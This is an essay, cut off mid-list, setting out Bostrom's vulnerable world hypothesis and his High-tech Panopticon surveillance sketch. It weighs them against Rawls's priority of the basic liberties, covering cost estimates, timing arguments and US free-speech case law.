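# Preventive Surveillance, the Vulnerable World Hypothesis and the Priority of Liberty

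## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the priority of liberty

Preventive surveillance means watching everyone in a population, suspect or not, so that the authorities can stop a grave crime before it happens. The most ambitious case for it starts from the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It holds, roughly, that some future technology will make civilization so easy to devastate that only near-perfect policing, or an authority able to bind states, could prevent the devastation. The best-known obstacle to this case comes from liberal political philosophy, especially from John Rawls, who argued in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981) that a state may not trade its citizens' basic liberties for other public goods, however large the gain.

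### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and many have been some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default ruins the civilization that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

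Bostrom's main example begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on that idea needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom then imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

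Bostrom follows Szilard through his options. Szilard's colleagues have little reason to withhold their work unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. With Einstein's help he might get Washington to shut every university physics department, but some of the expelled students would guess the reason. Scientists abroad would discover the method independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, and to enforce the ban with paid informants, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until too little industry remains for anyone to build another bomb.

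One bomber could ruin only one city, but hundreds of bombers acting separately could destroy civilization without any conspiracy. Bostrom calls the few people who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual", and he expects any large population to contain people who would use such a bomb out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which would be over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. He offers no count to support that figure, but he notes that two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, tried to get both nuclear and biological weapons.

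### What the hypothesis claims

Physics did not work out that way, and the VWH is a claim about the balls still in the urn. In Bostrom's formulation, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then "sufficiently" left the semi-anarchic default condition. That is his term for today's world order, which he describes by three features:

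- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
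- **Diverse motivations.** A great many people and states act on the familiar range of human motives, self-interest prominent among them, and a few actors belong to the apocalyptic residual.

An event counts as devastation if it does at least as much harm as killing 15 percent of humanity or cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. The Great Depression lowered world output by an estimated 15 percent or less, most of which came back within a few years.

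Bostrom names a stricter version of the hypothesis for readers who prefer to set the threshold at extinction. He chose a lower threshold because he wants to know when the harm of leaving things as they are would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He presumes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept far more of it if nothing else could prevent "occasional region-wide destruction", but a follower of Rawls need not agree.

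The hypothesis is also conditional, since it leaves open that a world with a black ball in its urn might survive, provided it changes in time. The change needed depends on the kind of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that individuals or small groups devastate civilization. | "Easy nukes" |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, are able to cause devastation and have strong incentives to do it. | "Safe first strike": a nuclear rivalry in which the side that shoots first comes through relatively unharmed |
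| Type-2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. | "Worse global warming": a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident. | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter |

Surveillance mainly addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities. If the materials are everywhere and some attackers do not fear punishment, the police have to catch each of those attackers during preparation, so they must already be watching. In Bostrom's sketch of such a system, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a camera and AI interprets the feed in real time. The more damage each attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. If a five-person team could build a single small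 nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably escape, but if the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, civilization would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom expects less from preventive surveillance for the other types of vulnerability. A government that sees everything inside its borders can still launch a first strike, and he suspects that stronger domestic control might make Type-2a dangers worse, because modern states have used such control to tax, conscript and propagandize for war. He prescribes global governance for these dangers. Polluters in a Type-2b case do their damage slowly, so a state can penalize them afterwards and tolerate a few who slip through, although he allows for exceptions, such as an invention that let criminal organizations grow far larger. In a Type-0 accident nobody intends harm, so there is no plot for the police to discover.

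Some dangers would call for both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state without adequate safeguards would endanger all the others. Bostrom considers a state that declines to install such safeguards because it values personal freedom or because its constitution protects privacy. He calls it a "delinquent member of the international community" and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates.

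Despite that strong language, the paper does not call for the system to be built. Bostrom regards the truth of the VWH as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims only to have found a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says little about the dangers of such powers, because he thinks people already know them well, and he gives no overall verdict.

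Even so, a pro tanto reason is weighed against other reasons, and Rawls denies that basic liberties may be weighed against the public good.

### Rawls's two principles

Rawls had published his theory, which he called justice as fairness, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The 1981 lecture is partly a reply to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had found gaps in the book's treatment of liberty. In the lecture's version of the theory, the first principle gives every citizen an equal right to a "fully adequate scheme" of basic liberties that is compatible with a similar scheme for everyone else. The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach and if they benefit the least advantaged members of society most.

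Rawls's basic liberties are freedom of thought and of conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that make up the rule of law. In *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, Pablo Gilabert (2015) quotes particular protections from Rawls's book, including freedom from arbitrary arrest and from psychological oppression. Liberty in general does not have the same standing, so although a government needs a sufficient reason to forbid anything, an ordinary reason is enough outside the list. The list does not name privacy, so anyone who objects to surveillance on Rawls's terms has to show how it affects the liberties that are listed.

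Rawls defends the principles with a thought experiment, the original position. Representatives of free and equal citizens must agree on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know nothing about their personal characteristics, their idea of a good life or their society's history, but they do know general facts about psychology, economics and the natural sciences. They choose from a short list of rival conceptions of justice that includes utilitarianism.

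Rawls works through the case of religion most fully. Representatives do not know whether the people they speak for belong to the majority faith or to a small sect. If they allowed minorities less freedom, hoping that those people would turn out to be in the majority, they would be gambling with something believers regard as non-negotiable. Rawls remarks that anyone willing to take that gamble does not know what a religious conviction is. The representatives therefore secure equal liberty of conscience before they settle anything about income or office. Rawls also argues that people need the basic liberties to develop and use what he calls the two moral powers, which are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good.

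### What priority rules out

Rawls gives the basic liberties "an absolute weight" against reasons of public good. For example, a government may not take away the political liberties of a group of citizens because they keep blocking policies needed for economic growth, however valuable that growth would be. Nor may it run a discriminatory draft in wartime because that would be the least disruptive way to raise an army.

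The rule holds even when the people who would gain are the same people whose liberties the state would limit. Defenders of surveillance can fairly say that it protects the people it watches, but for Rawls that is not enough to justify the exchange.

No single liberty is absolute, however. Liberties conflict, and a state may limit one for the sake of the others. Rawls distinguishes regulating a liberty from restricting it. Rules about who speaks when in a debate regulate speech, while a ban on arguing for a certain doctrine restricts it. Regulation is acceptable as long as it leaves intact the "central range" of each liberty, the core that people need for the two moral powers. Rawls develops the distinction for political speech and election finance. He does not say whether a camera in every home would count as regulation or restriction, and much of the later disagreement is about that.

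Rawls also changed the wording of the first principle. The 1971 version gave people a right to the "most extensive" system of liberties. By 1981 the principle required only an adequate one, because he no longer thought there was a single quantity to maximize. On his terms, then, it is not enough to justify mass surveillance by arguing that it would leave more liberty in the world on balance. But he does let the state restrict the content of a basic liberty when that is necessary to prevent a greater and more significant loss to the basic liberties. For political speech, he allows this only in a crisis in which free institutions can no longer work.

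The priority of liberty also requires "reasonably favorable conditions", meaning circumstances in which a society could establish the basic liberties and exercise them fully if it had the political will. These conditions depend on a society's culture, its experience in running institutions and its economic development, although it need not be especially rich. Rawls considered it evident that the United States met them in 1981.

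### Where survival belongs

Rawls holds that considerations such as growth and military convenience may not outweigh liberty. Protection from a black ball could be another benefit of this kind, though an enormous one, in which case it may not outweigh liberty either. Or it could come before liberty in the theory, since people must be alive to exercise their liberties.

Rawls left room for the second reading. Gilabert notes that Rawls accepted that a further principle may come before the first, requiring society to meet citizens' basic needs, at least as far as is necessary for them to understand and use their liberties. Porter and Gibbons build on this in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (2024), where they define an existential catastrophe as one that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise the two moral powers. The parties behind the veil know general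 facts, such as that a nuclear holocaust could destroy humanity, so they would care greatly about reducing the risk. Porter and Gibbons apply this point to voting and don't discuss surveillance. They conclude that the parties have a significant, though perhaps not decisive, reason to stop treating democracy as a requirement of justice, but they keep Rawls's other basic liberties in place. A defender of surveillance could still use their premise that the parties would care greatly about reducing existential risk.

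The premise supports less than such a defender might like. Porter and Gibbons point out that Rawls judged American conditions favorable while the country was living with a nuclear danger it had done too little to reduce, so on his view a standing threat does not suspend the priority of liberty. Their catastrophe also differs from Bostrom's. After a disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity, some countries would probably still have working courts and elections, and it is far from obvious that such a loss, though terrible, would take away the conditions of liberty everywhere. Porter and Gibbons's definition also covers a system of universal oppression from which humanity could never recover, and a surveillance state might become one.

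The dispute therefore depends on whether survival is one public good among others, which a state may pursue only as far as the basic liberties allow, or a condition of having any liberty at all, and neither Bostrom nor Rawls settles this question.

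## The case for building preventive surveillance before it is needed

Even if people must survive to have any liberty, a defender of surveillance still has to show that no milder measure would ensure survival. Bostrom argues for this by elimination. He lists four ways a vulnerable world could protect itself: restrict technological development, change what people want, police preventively or govern globally. He finds that the first two offer only limited protection and that secrecy, control of materials and deterrence do no better, which leaves preventive policing and global governance.

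### Why milder measures fall short

Bostrom calls a complete halt to technological development a non-starter, although it would prevent black balls. He counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technology, along with machines, so a halt would end inventive activity almost everywhere. He thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Selective restraint is more promising. Bostrom would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power does not justify making bombs easier to build. His broader principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection comes first, or at least soon afterwards. Even a month's delay can matter if a technology adds to the risk every month until someone develops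 a defense. But the principle does not help much in the worst cases, where the defense is far harder to develop than the weapon.

Changing people's motives may do little to reduce the risk, because some Type-1 technologies would let a single person devastate civilization. Against such a technology, reforming everyone in the apocalyptic residual except one person would achieve nothing. Shrinking the residual might help with technologies that would take hundreds of attackers, but Bostrom suggests that halving it would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent.

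That estimate reflects how little anyone knows about the power of future weapons. Suppose the residual contains 8,000 people, and let *n* be the number of attackers it takes to devastate civilization. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so *n* is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000. If 8,000 attackers would be enough, cutting the residual to 4,000 helps only when *n* is above 4,000. On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 8,000, the range above 4,000 makes up log 2 / log 8,000, or about 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of cases, 4,000 attackers are still enough. This result depends heavily on the assumption of an even spread. If there were good reason to expect *n* to be in the thousands, halving the residual would help much more.

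Changing motives would help more where the danger comes from states, because only a few governments would have to change. The possibility of a safe first strike would be far less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. In a Type-2b case, almost everyone would have to change. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of their annual income but ruins civilization if half of humanity does it. If people became twice as altruistic, and would give up 2 percent of their income instead of 1 percent to avoid doing harm, that would save civilization only if the act saved them between 1 and 2 percent.

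Attempts to keep research secret have a poor record. American agencies failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s, and a later argument over whether to publish bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom admits that this record is biased, since nobody hears about the secrets that scientists kept. But even if scientists keep a discovery secret, someone else can still make it.

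Controlling materials works only when the ingredients are rare, and the easy bomb's ingredients are not. Deterrence does not work on the apocalyptic residual. More caution and better risk assessment would help prevent some accidents, but caution in one laboratory does not make a reckless laboratory safer, and an assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.

Bostrom accepts that most of these measures are useful in some cases, but claims that none of them gives a general ability to withstand whatever comes out of the urn. A government worried about one particular danger, such as engineered pathogens, could screen laboratory workers, control DNA synthesis and improve its detection of outbreaks, and the argument by elimination does not show that this combination would fail. The argument also does not list defensive technology separately, although Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability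 closes once an affordable defense exists. It is therefore most persuasive to someone who expects the next black ball to be unforeseen.

### What the police would have to achieve

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 1.2 billion deaths in a world of eight billion people. If each of some 8,000 people in the residual could destroy one city and kill a million people, 1,200 successful attacks would reach the threshold, so the police would have to stop more than 85 percent of the attackers. If they stopped 99 percent, the remaining 80 attacks would kill 80 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Few governments would accept that many deaths, even though the total is below Bostrom's threshold.

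Police would have to be far more reliable against a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. If they had a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each of 8,000 independent attackers, they would still have about a 55 percent chance of missing at least one. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, they would have to miss no more than about one attacker in 800,000.

These numbers are based on the assumption that everyone in the residual can make the weapon and tries once. If making it took a trained team of five, there would be far fewer attempts, though nobody knows how many fewer. The calculation still shows why Bostrom asks for extremely high reliability and why he considers watching whole populations instead of lists of suspects.

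### The High-tech Panopticon

In Bostrom's sketch, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other features of the situation. If the software detects suspicious activity, it relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can talk to the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Arrests are reserved for the small fraction of wearers who ignore repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

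The surveillance system depends on AI because watching one person around the clock would otherwise take three people working eight-hour shifts. A country that relied on human watchers would need three times as many watchers as citizens.

Bostrom's proposal includes some privacy protections. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can remove faces and name tags from the recordings until an investigation needs them. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, the system sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full recording only if at least ten of those citizens vote to investigate further.

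All of these protections limit who sees the recordings and in what form, but not what the tag picks up, which includes everything the wearer types or reads. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break anyone's encryption, because they could look at the screen.

The system looks better when compared with what frightened governments might do without it. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter if that prevented another attack. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. He suggests that a partial version of the Panopticon could replace imprisonment, with only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wearing tags. Someone who cares about the liberty of the person might well prefer wearing a tag to being imprisoned, although the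 comparison assumes that the attacks have already begun.

### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the cost of surveillance fell to around $140 per person per year, everyone in the world could be monitored continuously for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that would be $1.12 trillion a year, which is less than 1 percent only if world GDP is above $112 trillion.

Bostrom's claim that the system would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP is roughly right, though a little optimistic at market exchange rates for 2019, when he published the paper. World GDP was then a little under $90 trillion, and with that year's smaller population the system would have cost about 1.2 percent of it. By 2025 world GDP had grown to roughly $117 trillion, partly through inflation, and the share had fallen to just under 1 percent. Purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar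 buying more in poorer countries, gives a larger world economy and so a smaller share of about 0.8 percent in 2019 and under 0.6 percent in 2025. That measure suits spending on local wages, while market rates are better for cameras and chips that countries buy abroad.

The weaker part is the $140 figure, which Bostrom offers as a condition and does not derive from the costs of the components. About 38 cents a day would have to cover the device, the transmission and analysis of continuous video, the monitoring stations and the police who respond. The figure is also an average. In a country with an income of $1,000 per head, $140 is 14 percent of national income, so rich states would probably have to subsidize the system in poor ones.

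Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money even if no black ball ever appeared, because it would nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. These savings depend on the system working as he describes. If he is right, states would have reasons to build it that are unrelated to the survival of civilization. He also thinks societies could drift towards total transparency simply because each step is convenient.

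### States that refuse

Even a country with good police is exposed to what other states do and to what they allow on their territory. For Type-2a dangers such as the safe first strike, Bostrom proposes an authority that could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, with inspections as intrusive as necessary. It might also keep its own arsenal in case a state tried to rearm.

Bostrom cites the Cold War as evidence that states will not deal with a catastrophic threat on their own. Both superpowers accepted that the nuclear threat was real and could have reduced it greatly by disarming. Instead, the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Yet Bostrom also credits treaties with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, and he cites the Montreal Protocol as a successful response to ozone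 depletion. Ordinary diplomacy has evidently worked some of the time, but he thinks it is too unreliable when a single failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom applies the same reasoning when he says that a state which refuses surveillance in the name of privacy would be "delinquent", because its refusal would endanger foreigners. A people may be free to run risks for the sake of its own privacy, but most of those at risk from a pandemic that began there would live elsewhere and would have had no say in its constitution. Bostrom would accept the refusal if the state had any other mechanism that prevented misuse with virtually perfect reliability.

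He is less particular about who should enforce the rule. He writes that, as far as the VWH is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a stabilization scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. The argument does not require fully legitimate means. He says legitimacy may be attractive for other reasons, but Rawls could hardly treat it as optional.

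### Why not wait?

Bostrom argues that even a government that accepted his earlier arguments might act too late if it did nothing until a black ball appeared. He imagines that a leading laboratory has just published a paper, and that a popular blogger is explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or even hours to respond. A reliable system for watching everyone would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support, so it would have to be in place before the danger appeared.

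Agreements between states are slower still. Negotiations can take decades, and by the time one reluctant government is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom notes that the time available could even be negative. Some people may deny the danger until the damage is done, and officials may be unable to explain the danger without revealing how to cause the damage.

He therefore suggests that states could build the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance but leave most of it unused. He concedes that a system on standby would make oppression more likely, but thinks that safeguards could reduce the danger and that a calmly planned system might be safer than one built in a panic.

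But a standby system that could be running within hours would have to be nearly complete. People would already need to have the tags at home, even if they were not yet wearing them, and the networks, officers and legal powers would have to be in place. The software would have to recognize preparations for a kind of attack discovered only days earlier. The government could not know that the system was reliable without testing it on a large number of people, so citizens would probably experience considerable surveillance before anyone declared an emergency.

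There may also be more warning than in the story of the blogger. Bostrom observes that some dangerous technologies would at first need specialized equipment, and that several years might pass before an average person could use them. Until then, only a limited group, such as biologists in a certain type of laboratory, could do the damage, and screening that group more closely would allow time for other measures. This is consistent with the timing argument, whose premise is only that warning may be short. But the value of building early depends on how likely short warning is, which Bostrom does not estimate.

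### The limits Bostrom sets

Bostrom says the VWH favors a limited expansion of state power, specifically the ability to suppress with extreme reliability acts that a very large supermajority of the population strongly condemns. This would cover destroying a city but not joining an unpopular church or party. He similarly limits global governance to problems where failure would devastate civilization, and says it need not include the power to make states cooperate on other matters.

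These limits apply to the system's purposes. A camera that can detect bomb-making in a kitchen can also detect a political meeting there, so keeping the system to its purpose would require law and institutional design. Bostrom adds that the condemnation should also come from a supermajority of domestic stakeholders weighted by their power, which makes the limit less democratic than it first sounds.

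Bostrom would start with much smaller measures. He suggests that governments track key biological materials and equipment, monitor scientists inside certain laboratories, expand background checks and require suppliers to know their customers. A few closely supervised companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that individuals would not own the machines. He also recommends better protection for whistleblowers, a stronger Biological Weapons Convention and more support for defensive work such as air filtration. Most of this is ordinary regulation of a hazardous industry, and a reader could support all of it while rejecting the Panopticon. But Bostrom cautions that such measures address only some of the possible black balls, perhaps only for a while, and that a general solution may still require the larger changes.

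### Earlier versions of the argument

Earlier writers had described a similar danger, and some had argued that the prospect of catastrophe weakens the case for some civil liberties. The astronomer Martin Rees warned in *Our Final Hour* (2003) that small groups and even individuals would soon be able to kill on a huge scale, and he gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner argued that governments should weigh civil liberties against catastrophic risks much as they weigh other costs and benefits, which Rawls rules out. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu denied in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that people have a moral right to privacy, and they recommended research into biomedical ways of improving human morality.

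Bostrom puts less hope in improving people's morals, for the numerical reasons already given, though he allows that slightly kinder people might be more willing to support strong institutions. He also thinks that most debates about surveillance consider the wrong scale of harm. They usually weigh privacy against terrorism, but even the attacks of September 11, 2001 were insignificant in scale by the standards of his paper. His main additions to his predecessors' work are a general argument that does not depend on any particular weapon and the claim that waiting for proof could be fatal.

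### What Bostrom has said since

Bostrom has been unenthusiastic about the Panopticon in later interviews. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2024, he said that people had accused him of advocating the freedom tag, but that he had chosen the name to emphasize how Orwellian it was. He said his gut feeling is "more on the side of the punks" who defy the state bureaucracy, but that on reflection he does not know what would make the future go best and is closer to agnostic.

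When asked what a good version of total transparency might look like, he compared it to life in a kibbutz or a small village, where people know each other's track records and a cheat cannot easily move on to the next victim. The comparison is partly apt, but villagers watch one another on fairly equal terms, whereas people wearing freedom tags cannot watch the officer who monitors them.

In the same interview, Bostrom said AI had changed what states can do with information they already collect. Security agencies have been able to record everyone's phone calls for decades, but they needed a human analyst to review the records of each person of interest. He thought that AI available in 2024, or very soon afterwards, could analyze what everybody says and writes and judge fairly accurately what they think of the government. Part of the capacity he wanted states to consider building in advance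 may therefore arrive even if no one decides to build it. This weakens the case for a special program, at least for communications. Analyzing communications would not show what people are doing with their hands, which is what the Panopticon is for.

He thinks the most likely source of a black ball is AI of an intermediate level, short of superintelligence, which might for example help someone design a biological weapon. He mentioned uses of AI that disturb social dynamics, such as surveillance and automated propaganda, as another possibility. He therefore sees surveillance as both a protection against black balls and a possible black ball itself.

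In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom still did not think the dangerous stage had begun, judging that AI and biotechnology were "at least a little bit off" from making civilization vulnerable to destruction. He listed both weapons of mass destruction and the running of totalitarian regimes as misuses of AI that the world will have to manage. He favored more cooperation between the great powers and suggested that Chinese investors buy shares in American AI companies and vice versa, so that each side would gain from the other's success. Cross-ownership is a much milder remedy than a global authority able to compel states, though he presented it only as a form of partial cooperation.

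Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people want it to do, could counter new biological weapons, help states avoid war and stabilize other dangerous trends. If such a system arrived soon, a surveillance network would be needed only until then, and one that took many years to build might not be ready in time. But the superintelligence could hardly stop a lone attacker without learning what that person was doing, so it might have to watch people as closely as the freedom officers would.

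## The case that the priority of liberty rules it out

In Bostrom's case for building surveillance early, the reason to prepare for a disaster grows with its estimated probability and size. Rawls rejected similar reasoning in American free speech law, where judges had spent half a century deciding when the state may punish dangerous speech. A strict liberal can use Rawls's reasons to argue against preventive surveillance.

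### How judges came to weigh speech against danger

In 1919 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Charles Schenck, a socialist who had circulated leaflets against the wartime draft. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that Congress may punish words that create a "clear and present danger" of an evil it has a right to prevent. Rawls traces this rule to Holmes's account of the law of attempts, which concerns how close a defendant came to completing a crime. The rule protects harmless speech, but a judge who follows it considers only the danger and overlooks the kind of speech. A week later Holmes upheld a ten-year prison sentence for Eugene Debs, who had run for president four times as a socialist. Debs had told an audience that the master class had declared the war for its own ends, but he had not called for violence.

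Rawls thinks the danger of political speech is irrelevant, because citizens need such speech to decide the most serious questions. He imagines the citizens of a democracy considering whether to renounce nuclear weapons and start disarming alone, despite a military rivalry with an autocracy. That decision could be highly dangerous, but he says they must still be free to argue for it, and the government must carry it out if they properly decide on it.

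Justice Louis Brandeis came closer to this view in a 1927 opinion. He held that the state may silence people only if the evil feared from their speech is so imminent that it might happen before anyone has time to answer them. Rawls admires the opinion but finds its list of evils too loose, since Brandeis included serious "political, economic, or moral" injury to the state.

In 1951 the Court dropped the requirement of imminence. It upheld the convictions of leaders of the American Communist Party in *Dennis v. United States*, and it adopted a formula from Learned Hand, the appeals court judge in the case. Hand's formula asks whether "the gravity of the 'evil' discounted by its improbability" justifies as much invasion of free speech as is necessary to avoid the danger. If *p* is the probability of the evil, *L* its gravity and *B* the cost to free speech, the state may restrict speech when

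*p* × *L* > *B*.

Rawls remarks that this reads like a maxim of decision theory. It would suit a constitution meant to maximize the net sum of social advantages, because free speech would then be one advantage among many, and a remote evil would count as much as a near one once the judge had discounted it. He concedes that Brandeis's insistence on imminence may look irrational, and sometimes even suicidal, to anyone who thinks this way. But he objects to the starting point, because a constitution that gives priority to the basic liberties does not weigh them against other social advantages.

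### The vulnerable world hypothesis in Hand's terms

For Bostrom (2019), the strength of the reason for surveillance depends on the probability of the VWH. This is the left side of Hand's inequality, with the devastation of civilization as *L*. Bostrom's elimination of milder measures serves the same purpose as Hand's phrase about what is necessary. Imminence plays no part, since the hypothesis is only that a black ball will come out "at some point".

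With an *L* this large, the formula could justify almost anything. Bostrom's threshold is 1.2 billion deaths, so a 1 percent chance of reaching it is an expected loss of 12 million lives, and a chance of one in 10,000 is still an expected loss of 120,000. The government in *Dennis* had to argue that a small party might someday overthrow the state, while a government that relied on the VWH would only have to assert a modest probability of catastrophe that nobody could check.

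Bostrom offers only a pro tanto reason, whereas Hand told courts how to decide. But even a pro tanto reason is meant to be weighed against others, and a strict liberal denies that the public good should be weighed against a basic liberty. The same liberal can agree that the danger is an excellent reason to fund air filters or regulate DNA synthesis, because such measures don't restrict basic liberties.

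Rawls is less strict about probability than the 1981 lecture suggests. The philosopher Thomas Pogge points out in *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* that *A Theory of Justice* accepts some strict-liability laws, which punish people who were not at fault, when those laws reduce the danger to everyone's basic liberties by more than they restrict them. Citizens may accept such a law as "the lesser of two evils". Rawls was evidently willing to compare risks as long as there were liberties on both sides, and liberals who would accept surveillance to protect liberty build on that. But he consistently refuses to weigh liberty against security, wealth or welfare as such.

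### The constitutional crisis test

In place of Hand's formula, Rawls proposes that the state may restrict political speech only in "a constitutional crisis of the requisite kind". This is a crisis in which free political institutions cannot work effectively or take the measures needed to preserve themselves. Even then, the restriction must be more or less temporary, its sole purpose must be to preserve those institutions and the other basic liberties, and there must be no other way to prevent their loss.

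War does not meet this test, and neither does a foreseeable threat to the existence of the state. Rawls argues that restricting political speech always suspends democracy at least in part, and that a threat to the state does not show that democracy has stopped working. A good constitution includes democratic procedures for emergencies, so the government should use them. He points out that the United States held free elections in 1862–64, during the Civil War. If no crisis met the test then, he says, surely none has before or since. He suspects that a country with a vigorous democratic tradition would never face such a crisis unless an outside force overwhelmed it.

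Officials must also be able to argue from the specific situation that democratic institutions cannot cope. It is not enough for officials to announce that a grave danger exists and that they are dealing with it. Rawls admits that he has no systematic account of the line between an emergency and a crisis, and relies on historical cases in which people can recognize the difference.

The danger that Bostrom describes clearly fails the test today, because legislatures can still meet, hear evidence about pathogens and pass laws on laboratories. Surveillance on standby would also fail, because it is meant to be ready before any crisis. The test might be met if a bomb became easy to make and cities were being destroyed faster than a legislature could respond. Even then, Rawls would allow only a temporary suspension, and the emergency would have no end unless someone found a defense. Rawls designed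 the test for interruptions of democracy, and it gives no guidance on what should happen if the interruption has to be permanent.

### From speech to surveillance

Rawls wrote the crisis test for political speech, and surveillance does not forbid anyone to speak. But his wider rule covers all the basic liberties. It allows the state to restrict the content of a basic liberty only to prevent a greater loss, direct or indirect, to the basic liberties. A strict liberal can therefore apply the crisis test to whatever part of surveillance restricts political speech, and the wider rule to the rest. The word "content" fits some liberties badly, since it is hard to say what the content of freedom from arbitrary arrest is, but his intention seems clear enough.

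A better reason to doubt that the argument carries over is that it depends on revolutions needing a great many people. Rawls was answering judges who feared that a single piece of revolutionary speech could lead to the destruction of the state. He replied that a moderately well-governed democracy is not so fragile. People have a certain natural political virtue, an idea he takes from John Locke, and they do not revolt unless they have suffered serious injustice for some time and see no other remedy. Where speech is free, their grievances come into the open early, and wise leaders treat talk of revolution as a warning. But one person could use an easily made bomb or a home-made pathogen, and that person may have no grievance that any reform could satisfy, so the political virtue of ordinary citizens gives no protection against the apocalyptic residual.

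A strict liberal can accept this and still resist the conclusion. The difference between a pamphlet and a pathogen is a reason to ban the pathogen and recipes for making it, but not obviously a reason to record everyone else's private conversations. Rawls protects speech according to its role in the exercise of the two moral powers, and he gives no special protection to libel or incitement to imminent violence. A weapons recipe could plausibly be treated the same way, because it does little to help citizens judge whether their society is just.

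Popular support, which Bostrom expects after the loss of a few cities, would not make the system permissible under the priority of liberty. Rawls holds that the basic liberties are inalienable. An agreement to give one up has no legal force, and a majority may not take one away from all citizens, including its own members, however overwhelming or lasting its preference.

### What constant monitoring does to the listed liberties

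Surveillance on the scale of the High-tech Panopticon would touch most of Rawls's list, though some liberties more than others.

- **Freedom of thought and political liberties.** The tag would capture even a draft that its wearer decides not to publish. Unless the designers made an exception, it would also record how the wearer votes, which would end the secret ballot. Bostrom concedes that people who believe everything is on the record may become "more guarded and blandly conventional".
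- **Liberty of conscience.** Rawls includes the freedom and integrity of the internal life of religious associations in the central range of this liberty. An officer who can listen to a confession or a service has entered that internal life, even if he never intervenes.
- **Freedom of association.** A system that identifies everyone in a room has a membership list for every party, union and church. Bostrom acknowledges that a ruling ideology or an intolerant majority could use ubiquitous surveillance to deny unpopular people a refuge in anonymity.
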